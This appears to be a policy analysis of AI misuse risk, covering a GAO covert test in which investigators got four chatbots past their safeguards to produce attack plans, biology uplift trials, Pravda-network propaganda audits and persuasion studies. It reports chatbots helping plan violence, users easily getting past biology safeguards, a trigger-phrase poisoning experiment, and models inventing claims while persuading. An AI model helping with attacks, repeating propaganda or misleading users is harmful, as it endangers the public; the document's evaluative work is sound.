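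A chatbot that usually refuses may still help a persistent user. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes an earlier test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tried ten chatbots in 18 scenarios involving planned violence, and eight were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. Yet Claude was one of the four chatbots that gave GAO's investigators an attack plan a few months later. The results do not contradict each other, because the tasks were different and the models may have changed. The earlier test probably mainly measured how willing the chatbots were to help, while GAO's measured how much a determined user could get out of them.

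### What the companies replied

All four companies told the agency that they had improved their products since the spring, which only a retest could confirm. According to FedScoop's summary of their replies, they generally pointed to their existing policies and said that models make mistakes or that the technology cannot prevent every malicious use.

Anthropic wrote that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. This is a sensible principle, but the investigators got through every layer between a prompt and a finished plan. Some other layers, such as staff who review suspicious accounts or warn the police, may take longer than 12 hours to act. A covert test that ends when the plan is finished does not measure those layers well.

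Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models, and the test's design supports the objection. The chatbots did not all face the same scenario, and each had only one run. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The differences between the plans also largely track the scenarios. Both bombing plans gave an exact date and time, while one grid plan gave only a season and the other gave no timing. Ranking the chatbots by how detailed their plans were might therefore reflect differences between the scenarios. GAO's main finding still stands, because it requires only that each product produced a viable plan once.

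### Hours instead of weeks or months

GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new". This is easy to believe for the technical part of a bombing plan, given what the Justice Department had found 29 years earlier. GAO bases its argument on speed, saying that the chatbots turned existing information into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months".

The hours were measured in the test, but the weeks or months are an estimate, because no group of investigators planned the same attacks with a search engine alone. The estimate may be reasonable, and people who investigate bombings for a living would be well placed to make it. But the size of the gain depends entirely on that estimate. The chatbot saved nearly two months if a competent person with a search engine needs two months, but only a day or so if that person needs a weekend.

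The 12-hour figure covers only the time the chatbots took to generate the plans. The investigators then needed further research, surveillance and interviews to find out whether the plans were any good, and an attacker could not ask a bomb squad commander to review them. If the weeks or months include the time a person would spend checking sources and rejecting bad ones, the agency is comparing an unchecked draft with a checked plan. The investigators may also have been faster than most offenders because they already knew how to get past the safeguards.

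Planning is also only part of the time an attack takes. If planning takes three weeks, and obtaining materials and building the weapon take another six, a chatbot that cuts planning to a day shortens the whole project by about a third. That is a real gain, but a much smaller one than going from weeks to hours.

Even so, faster planning could matter beyond the days it saves. Somebody who has to read for weeks may lose interest, have second thoughts or attract a relative's attention. A search engine also requires the user to know what to look for and to recognise bad instructions, and people who lack that knowledge may never finish a plan. For them, the useful comparison is between having a plan and having none. GAO's test could not measure this either, because it used trained investigators, who would not be the ones to give up.

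Testing the claim would not have been hard. A second team could have been given the same scenarios, a search engine and 12 hours, and experts could have graded both sets of plans blind. Biology researchers have run comparisons of this kind, as did Gupta and colleagues in their planning trial, but that trial concerned different weapons, so the figure for bombs and the grid is still missing.

### Browsing or training?

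In its letter to Hassan, GAO says generative AI can synthesise information from a variety of internet sources, which could mean either browsing or recall from training. The bombing plans are only weak evidence of which it was. ABC News reported that the plans' dates were tied to scheduled public events. A model would be more likely to get those dates from recent pages, though some events recur every year and organisers announce others long in advance. The chemistry of explosives changes so little that a model could easily have learned it in training.

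The test cannot separate what the chatbots drew from browsing from what they drew from training, because investigators ran each chatbot only once and could not compare its plans with and without web access. Even with a log of the pages a chatbot opened, investigators would not know what it could have written without them. The results are therefore evidence about finished products, with whatever mixture of browsing and training each one used.

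A blocklist of sites that the chatbot may not open might have removed part of the plans if the technical instructions came from web pages, but it would have had no effect if they came from training. Either way, it would not have kept out the everyday facts that made the plans specific, because nobody would put an events calendar or a street map on a blocklist. The House of Lords kept such things outside section 58 for much the same reason.

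### Attacks in which people used chatbots

Investigators have also found chatbot records after real attacks. In May 2025 a bomber killed himself and injured four other people in Palm Springs, California. Federal prosecutors later charged a second man with shipping him chemicals, which a chatbot could not have done. The complaint cites records showing that the bomber used an AI chat program to research explosives, but it does not establish that he learned anything he could not have found with a search engine.

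Four months earlier, a serving soldier had killed himself and set off an explosion in Las Vegas. The police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, among other things. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given him warnings and information already publicly available on the internet. GAO conceded the same about the information in its own test, but OpenAI offered this as a defence. OpenAI's point about the information is fair, but it does not establish how much time or effort the chatbot saved him. His military training makes that even harder to judge, because he may have needed less help than most people.

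According to ABC News, authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. ABC News also reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. A failure like that would be a success for the safeguards only if it happened because the model refused, not because its advice was poor or the users lacked parts and skill.

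Attackers now use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else, so a chat log alone does not show that the chatbot contributed to an attack. Better evidence would be a case in which someone failed with public instructions, then succeeded after a chatbot found the mistake. Troubleshooting is also where a chatbot differs most from a search engine, because a web page cannot answer a reader's question about what they did wrong.

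## Biology: trials of people with a search engine and people with a model

The most common objection to worries about browsing models is that a person can look up anything a model can. If that is right, people with a model should do no better than people with a browser. GAO's covert test could not be used to check this because nobody in it planned an attack with only a search engine, but researchers in biology have checked it in at least ten trials since 2023.

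The objection is convincing for single facts, which a search engine returns in seconds, but less so for a long task with many chances to go wrong. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues in reply that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website cannot help someone who gets stuck halfway through. But models can also mislead people, and plenty of people learn difficult things from websites. The strength of the reply depends on how well people do in practice with a model compared with a search engine.

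### Ordinary science and unwritten skill

A paper that could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen is usually an ordinary study of how a disease works, written by academics and read by vaccine developers. Neither its tone nor its place of publication marks it as dangerous, so it is harder to recognise than a bomb-making manual.

In 2011, two laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists with a legitimate need would get the details privately.

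Nobody found a workable way to decide who qualified to receive the details, or to share them without running into export and freedom-of-information laws. In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay, partly because teams watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses needed the data. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, supporting publication unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to six for the other. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

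Specialists spent months on the second paper and were still split two to one. A classifier has to label a web page in a fraction of a second, and for papers like this one there is no agreed label to train it on.

A published method also omits much of what a person needs to know to carry it out, which biologists call tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, divide this knowledge into judgement that experts could write down but seldom do, muscle memory, and know-how spread across a team. They think people overrate it as a safeguard. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, whereas diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

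Part of their evidence is the number of people who learn laboratory work, including some 7,500 students who enter an annual biology competition. However, most students have teachers and a working laboratory. Their success shows that people can teach these skills, but it is weaker evidence about whether someone could learn them alone, with only a computer for help.

### Plans on paper

The first trials asked people only for written answers. In 2023 RAND had small teams role-play planning a biological attack over seven weeks, some with the internet and some with a language model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists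 and by 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most. A 2024 Anthropic trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts also found no significant uplift, according to a table of earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues compiled.

Anthropic got a different result in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic hired eight to ten people per group through two contracting firms, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and those with Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 1.70 times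 as high. If these ratios compare average percentage scores, the internet-only group cannot have averaged more than about 40%, because nobody can score above 100%. Anthropic also reports that plans written with its Claude 4 models contained substantially fewer critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to ruin the plan.

With groups this small, the 2.53 figure is very uncertain. The trial also removed the model's safeguards, so participants may have got more from it than an ordinary customer could. A year later, Gupta and colleagues' own planning trial did not confirm a material gain for biological weapons.

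Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help people who have a basic scientific education, so it released the model with stricter protections as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for the same reason.

### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices harder and more varied work in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means done on a computer). The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Their eight sets of biology problems ranged from multiple-choice questions to design tasks that allowed up to 13 hours. Everyone could search the internet, and the model group could also use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway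 through the trial, Claude Opus 4.

The main result is that people with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Other papers have repeated that figure, but it is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly a factor of three and a half. The gain is still large, although people with models still got more than four in five questions wrong.

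On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored an average of 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without models scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had both scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these results don't show that the novices had become better virologists than the experts.

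The sample is also smaller than the total of 57 participants suggests. Forty-seven of them had scientific or technical backgrounds and typically did one coding or design task each. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions in the remaining six sets, alternating between working with and without models. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but ten people is still a small sample. Zhang and colleagues say that most of these participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist with a frustrating search when they had no model.

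The internet-only group outscored the model group on only one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem, by 58% to 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper for this problem, and they suspect that this removed the hardest part of the task, finding the right literature. The result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. If their explanation is right, though, much of a model's value to a beginner lies in finding the right source, and the model helps less once the beginner has it.

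On several sets of questions, the models scored higher alone than the people using them did. On one molecular biology set, the best model got 49% by itself and the novices with models got 25%. Many participants apparently overruled good answers or asked poor questions, so the trial may understate what a more practised user could do.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards. That figure counts everyone who gave no indication of difficulty, including people who never mentioned the subject. The safeguards did not stop the work, but the percentage is poor evidence of how easy people found it to get past them.

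### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The research group Active Site ran the trial with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

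Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety and, before the random assignment, in using language models. The model group could use the best systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

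The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people who had the best models of the day for two months did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no models (6.6%). Taken alone, these figures support the objection.

But the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate from 6.6% to about a quarter of that, or raising it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

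The model group did better on most of the smaller measures. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but Hong and colleagues made many comparisons, and some would look significant by chance. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet-only group reached the step.

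The researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a fivefold benefit on such tasks looks very unlikely for those models and users.

Two smaller laboratory trials had given different results. Anthropic's 2024 pilot with eight people found no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, though the procedures were basic. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure with bacteria over three days. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference,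 a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

A written test gives partial credit for a partly correct plan, but someone who completes only part of an experiment has nothing to submit. This difference alone could explain why the models in Hong and colleagues' trial helped people get further without helping more of them finish.

Laboratory work also involves things that text conveys badly, such as how healthy cells look. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have. In the larger trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, so the models had no images of what had gone wrong on those participants'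 benches.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans explain the trial's result differently from the many people who took it as proof that tacit knowledge still protects us. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right components and method, a problem a computer should be good at.

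The notebooks showed that only 29 people had a combination of components and a method that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered the right components along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41% (12 of 29) instead of the 21% (12 of 56) that had made poor lab technique seem to be the main obstacle.

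The 41% success rate is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. But if all 60 people who ordered materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice and answered vague questions poorly. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

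The internet-only group's results also weaken the argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier. More than half of those beginners learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher or a model. That supports Jia and colleagues' claim about basic skills, although only 6.6% completed the core tasks, which shows how quickly the difficulties add up. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and staff had already split the work into separate tasks.

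It is unclear who gains most from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the benefit in the cell culture task, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so they were unlikely to detect such an effect.

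### Stronger models, different comparisons

The models in the two large trials date from mid-2025. METR (2026), a research group whose staff helped run the laboratory trial, notes that companies released four new leading models during the trial's eight weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, because companies usually release a model only days or weeks after finishing it.

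Written tests are quicker than trials, but they are becoming less useful as a warning. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the most difficult ones.

Anthropic has since tested people with more training. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make it fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Every participant's protocol had at least one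 critical failure. The model alone averaged 4.0, so the biologists seem to have added little.

Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. In an earlier trial, ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse, since the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Results from trials this small can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the model.

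A second trial asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview, with web search, to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. A search engine does not challenge bad ideas either, but it doesn't usually develop them into a detailed plan, and a beginner may find the detail persuasive.

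Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can give people with only basic technical training significant help with known biological or chemical weapons. MCNAIR notes this in a review of the company's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and urges the company to run larger human trials. The assumption is a sensible precaution, but it goes beyond what the laboratory trial found and gives the company less reason to measure how much the models help novices.

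The newest trial compares a model with another model instead of a search engine. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning exercise, with no laboratory work, that tested whether Reflection's model Beam helped a novice more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The company says the result is not statistically significant. Comparing two models makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release another one, because a novice's best alternative may now be a rival's chatbot. But two equally dangerous models would give a ratio of 1, so the comparison does not show how dangerous either one is.

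The two large trials kept AI summaries away from the internet-only group, and Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. Both choices make a model's effect easier to isolate, but the baseline no longer matches ordinary web search, since many searches now return an answer written by a model.

Even a large gain in the laboratory would not increase the danger by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of specialists and people with strong forecasting records, who thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a forecast, and the same people had expected much more uplift in the first trial (27% success with models and 12% without) than it found. But it does allow for the many other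 things an attacker would need, including materials, money and a willingness to kill.

### Both groups had the internet

These trials only partly answer the objection. In desk-based tasks, people with models often did much better than people who could search the same web, so access to a search engine does not guarantee success. In laboratory work, the models of 2025 gave little or no advantage, and nobody yet knows how much of that was due to the models' mistakes.

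Both groups usually had the internet, so the trials measure how much a model helps people who can already search the web. They don't measure how much web access adds to a model, because every group with a model could reach the web through the model, a browser or both. Some of the models could browse: Zhang and colleagues' participants had a Google research tool that reads web pages and writes reports, and the Los Alamos group had a similar mode in ChatGPT. The gain from 5% to 17% could have come mostly from what the models learned in training or mostly from pages they found. Blocking web pages could do much good only in the second case.

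Separating the model's effect from that of web access would require a group with an offline model and no browser. Researchers have instead tested models alone, with and without the web. METR says that most of the cost of a laboratory trial is fixed, so letting participants use another model is fairly simple. Adding a group is harder because it needs its own participants. With success rates near 6%, even 76 or 77 people per group were too few.

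## Propaganda sites and research on persuasion

Propaganda, unlike a biology paper, can deceive a chatbot's users as well as help someone who means harm. A propagandist might use research on persuasion to learn which messages change people's minds, but that research doesn't mislead its readers.

A browsing model can reach both propaganda sites and research on persuasion. Auditors have often measured how many false claims chatbots repeat, but there is much less evidence on whether reading persuasion research would make a model more persuasive. The largest experiments suggest that a propagandist might gain more from ordinary facts than from that research.

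### The Pravda network

In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed a coordinated group of websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. Researchers now call it the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, gives its size as more than 190 sites, while Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives 150. The sites only copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

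The network targets 49 countries in dozens of languages, according to an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The AI Incident Database reproduces the audit. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, counted 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. It suspects that the network's operators are writing more for chatbots than for people. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with claims in the hope that large language models (LLMs) will pick them up.

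### Through training or through search

Pravda pages could enter a model's training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that the archive held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of the archive contains roughly two billion items, so even if a single release held all 40,000 pages, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

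Developers also filter the archive before training on it. To see what gets through, DFRLab gave a Meta model the opening of a known article and checked whether the model could continue it. The model reproduced a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether any model has learned from Pravda.

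DFRLab also cites an experiment in which as few as 250 planted documents taught large models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing a model's account of a war that thousands of newspapers cover is probably much harder.

The other route is live search, in which the model opens a Pravda page and may repeat what it reads. DFRLab points out that a company can close this route at once by putting the Pravda sites on a blocklist, whereas removing something from a trained model requires expensive retraining. Developers can also remove the sites from the data before training, as *TildeOpen LLM* did.

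A blocklist works less well once other sites repeat the blocked sites' claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts. A chatbot that never opens a Pravda page could still read a Wikipedia article that relies on one, and few companies would block Wikipedia.

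### Before and after web search

NewsGuard regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes the method used in August 2025. NewsGuard put ten false claims to each of ten chatbots. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody who wanted to spread it, which produced 300 answers in total.

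NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results with those from August 2024 and attributes the change to the spread of live web search. The June edition, Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), and the July edition, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), show how much the figures vary from month to month.

| Edition | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
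|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled between the two Augusts, but the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling overall.

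The comparison also depends heavily on the month. If NewsGuard had stopped in July 2025, it would have reported that false answers had risen only from 18% to 20% and that correct answers had jumped to 75%. The chatbots are unlikely to have become so much worse in the following month. Each edition tests only ten claims, so two or three difficult ones can change the totals substantially.

NewsGuard's figures also cannot show how much of the change came from web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that during the year developers had both given chatbots web access and made them answer more questions. NewsGuard did not test the same chatbots with search switched off.

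The results for individual chatbots do not follow a simple pattern either. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity's rate of false answers rose from zero in 2024 to 46% in August 2025. Perplexity has searched the web since its launch, so gaining web search cannot explain the rise. Mistral's chatbot stayed at 37%. In 2025, ChatGPT was at 40% and Claude had the lowest rate, at 10%. With 30 questions per chatbot, Claude's 10% is three answers.

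NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly editions. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that more than 28% of answers from 11 chatbots were false, about the same share as in June 2025. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) covers the same 11 products and another set of ten claims, but NewsGuard gives the rate only to readers who request the full report.

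### The Harvard audit

NewsGuard's best-known audit of the Pravda network, from March 2025, found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24%, counting both false answers and non-answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

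Most of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda said that the claims were unverified or linked them to known disinformation. But a third of them presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports, and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. A reader could conclude that the facts were in dispute when only one side had any evidence.

Of the chatbots, Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, which works out at 14 of the 21 cases. Copilot gave nearly all the Pravda citations, so Gemini's mistakes must have come mostly from something other than Pravda pages that it cited. It may have drawn on its training, other websites or pages it read without citing.

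The effective sample is smaller than 416 because three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time. Repeating a question shows how consistent a chatbot is but shows little about how it would handle other questions. The 5% figure comes from 13 English-language questions, so it is no more precise an estimate of everyday risk than NewsGuard's 33%.

### How the questions change the answer

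Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard. Another five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, with names and details that no reputable outlet had covered, and three concerned well-known false claims that journalists had widely debunked. Each question produced 32 answers. Of the answers to NewsGuard's questions, 14 of 160 (9%) cited Pravda, compared with 20 of 160 (12.5%) for those based on obscure stories and none of 96 for those about well-known claims.

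An auditor could therefore have reported any rate from zero to 12.5% for the same chatbots on the same day by changing the mix of questions. Results also varied between questions within one group. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) lists one NewsGuard question, about whether Ukraine's president had banned a social network, that led to no Pravda citations.

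Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern more to data voids, topics with little reliable coverage, than to successful grooming. A search tool will find plenty of corrections to a famous conspiracy theory, but if someone asks about an invented incident at a named laboratory, the only matching page may be the one where the story was made up.

The two explanations are partly compatible. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day creates its own data voids when it makes up stories, because nobody else has written about them. Lawfare describes how false stories fill these voids after fringe outlets have repeated them often enough. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids deliberately, but their audit makes it less likely that Pravda has changed how chatbots answer questions on well-covered subjects.

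NewsGuard's method also raises its rates because a third of its requests pose as coming from a propagandist who wants the false claim written up. A chatbot that complied with every such request and answered every honest question correctly would score 33%, though it would have deceived none of its users. The rate therefore combines the risk of misleading innocent people with the risk of helping propagandists. Alyukov and colleagues also complain that the March audit's rate included some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation, and that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions.

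Neither audit measured how often people ask questions like these. If they seldom ask about obscure stories, the Harvard figure is closer to their experience. But after a false story goes viral, many people may ask about it before any newspaper has checked it. Talbot and Olson attribute some of the failures NewsGuard found to the scarcity of reliable coverage during breaking news.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

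These audits don't compare chatbots' answers with what people would have found without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard that included this comparison. In July 2026 NewsGuard asked the six most-used chatbots in the United States 30 questions, a neutral one and a leading one about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. All six chatbots had web access, and NewsGuard did not pose as a propagandist in any of the questions.

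The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. When one leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though the scoring was generous to search results. A page of results counted as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a single good link was enough to pass, even if few users would have clicked it.

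The AI summaries that search engines show above their results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. The summaries also use live search, so web access alone does not explain the chatbots' success. The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search results linked to them, and sometimes commented on a source's credibility. For one chatbot, Claude, such sites appeared more often in the answers that failed.

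A Google spokesperson objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. The objection is reasonable if the results are used to estimate how often people encounter falsehoods, but it matters less for the comparison with search engines, which were given the same questions.

Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, received misinformation from several models both before and after it published corrections. Filling a data void evidently doesn't always help, perhaps because the search tool misses the correction or the chatbot never searches. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that six chatbots were much less reliable on emerging news when the questions were flawed. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examines how chatbots surface Russian state media. Audits in several languages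 add a further difficulty.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A propagandist may care more about how well a chatbot can argue than about which pages it repeats. Academics have published a great deal on persuasion, including studies of storytelling, appeals to moral values and messages tailored to the recipient.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) compared several of these approaches in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with the change in a group that had no persuasive conversation.

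The models moved opinion by 8.34 points when told only to be persuasive, and by 10.60 points, or 27% more, when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. The next-best technique added 1.37 points to the 8.34-point baseline. Some techniques did worse than no technique, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a style of sympathetic conversation that campaigners use on doorsteps.

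Personalisation, which worries many people, added even less in these conversations. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on participants' age, politics and other details. Across all the methods, the average gain was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64).

Models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. A language model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

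The false claims themselves do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information in one test, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones and adds false ones. Both true and false claims then make the case seem well supported.

Developers' training choices affected persuasiveness more than personalisation did. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the persuasive effect of a small model, which can run on a laptop, from about six points to nine by choosing its most promising replies. A propagandist with limited money could do something similar without any company's permission.

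### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 donation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to newer models and human opponents. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for cash prizes. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1.

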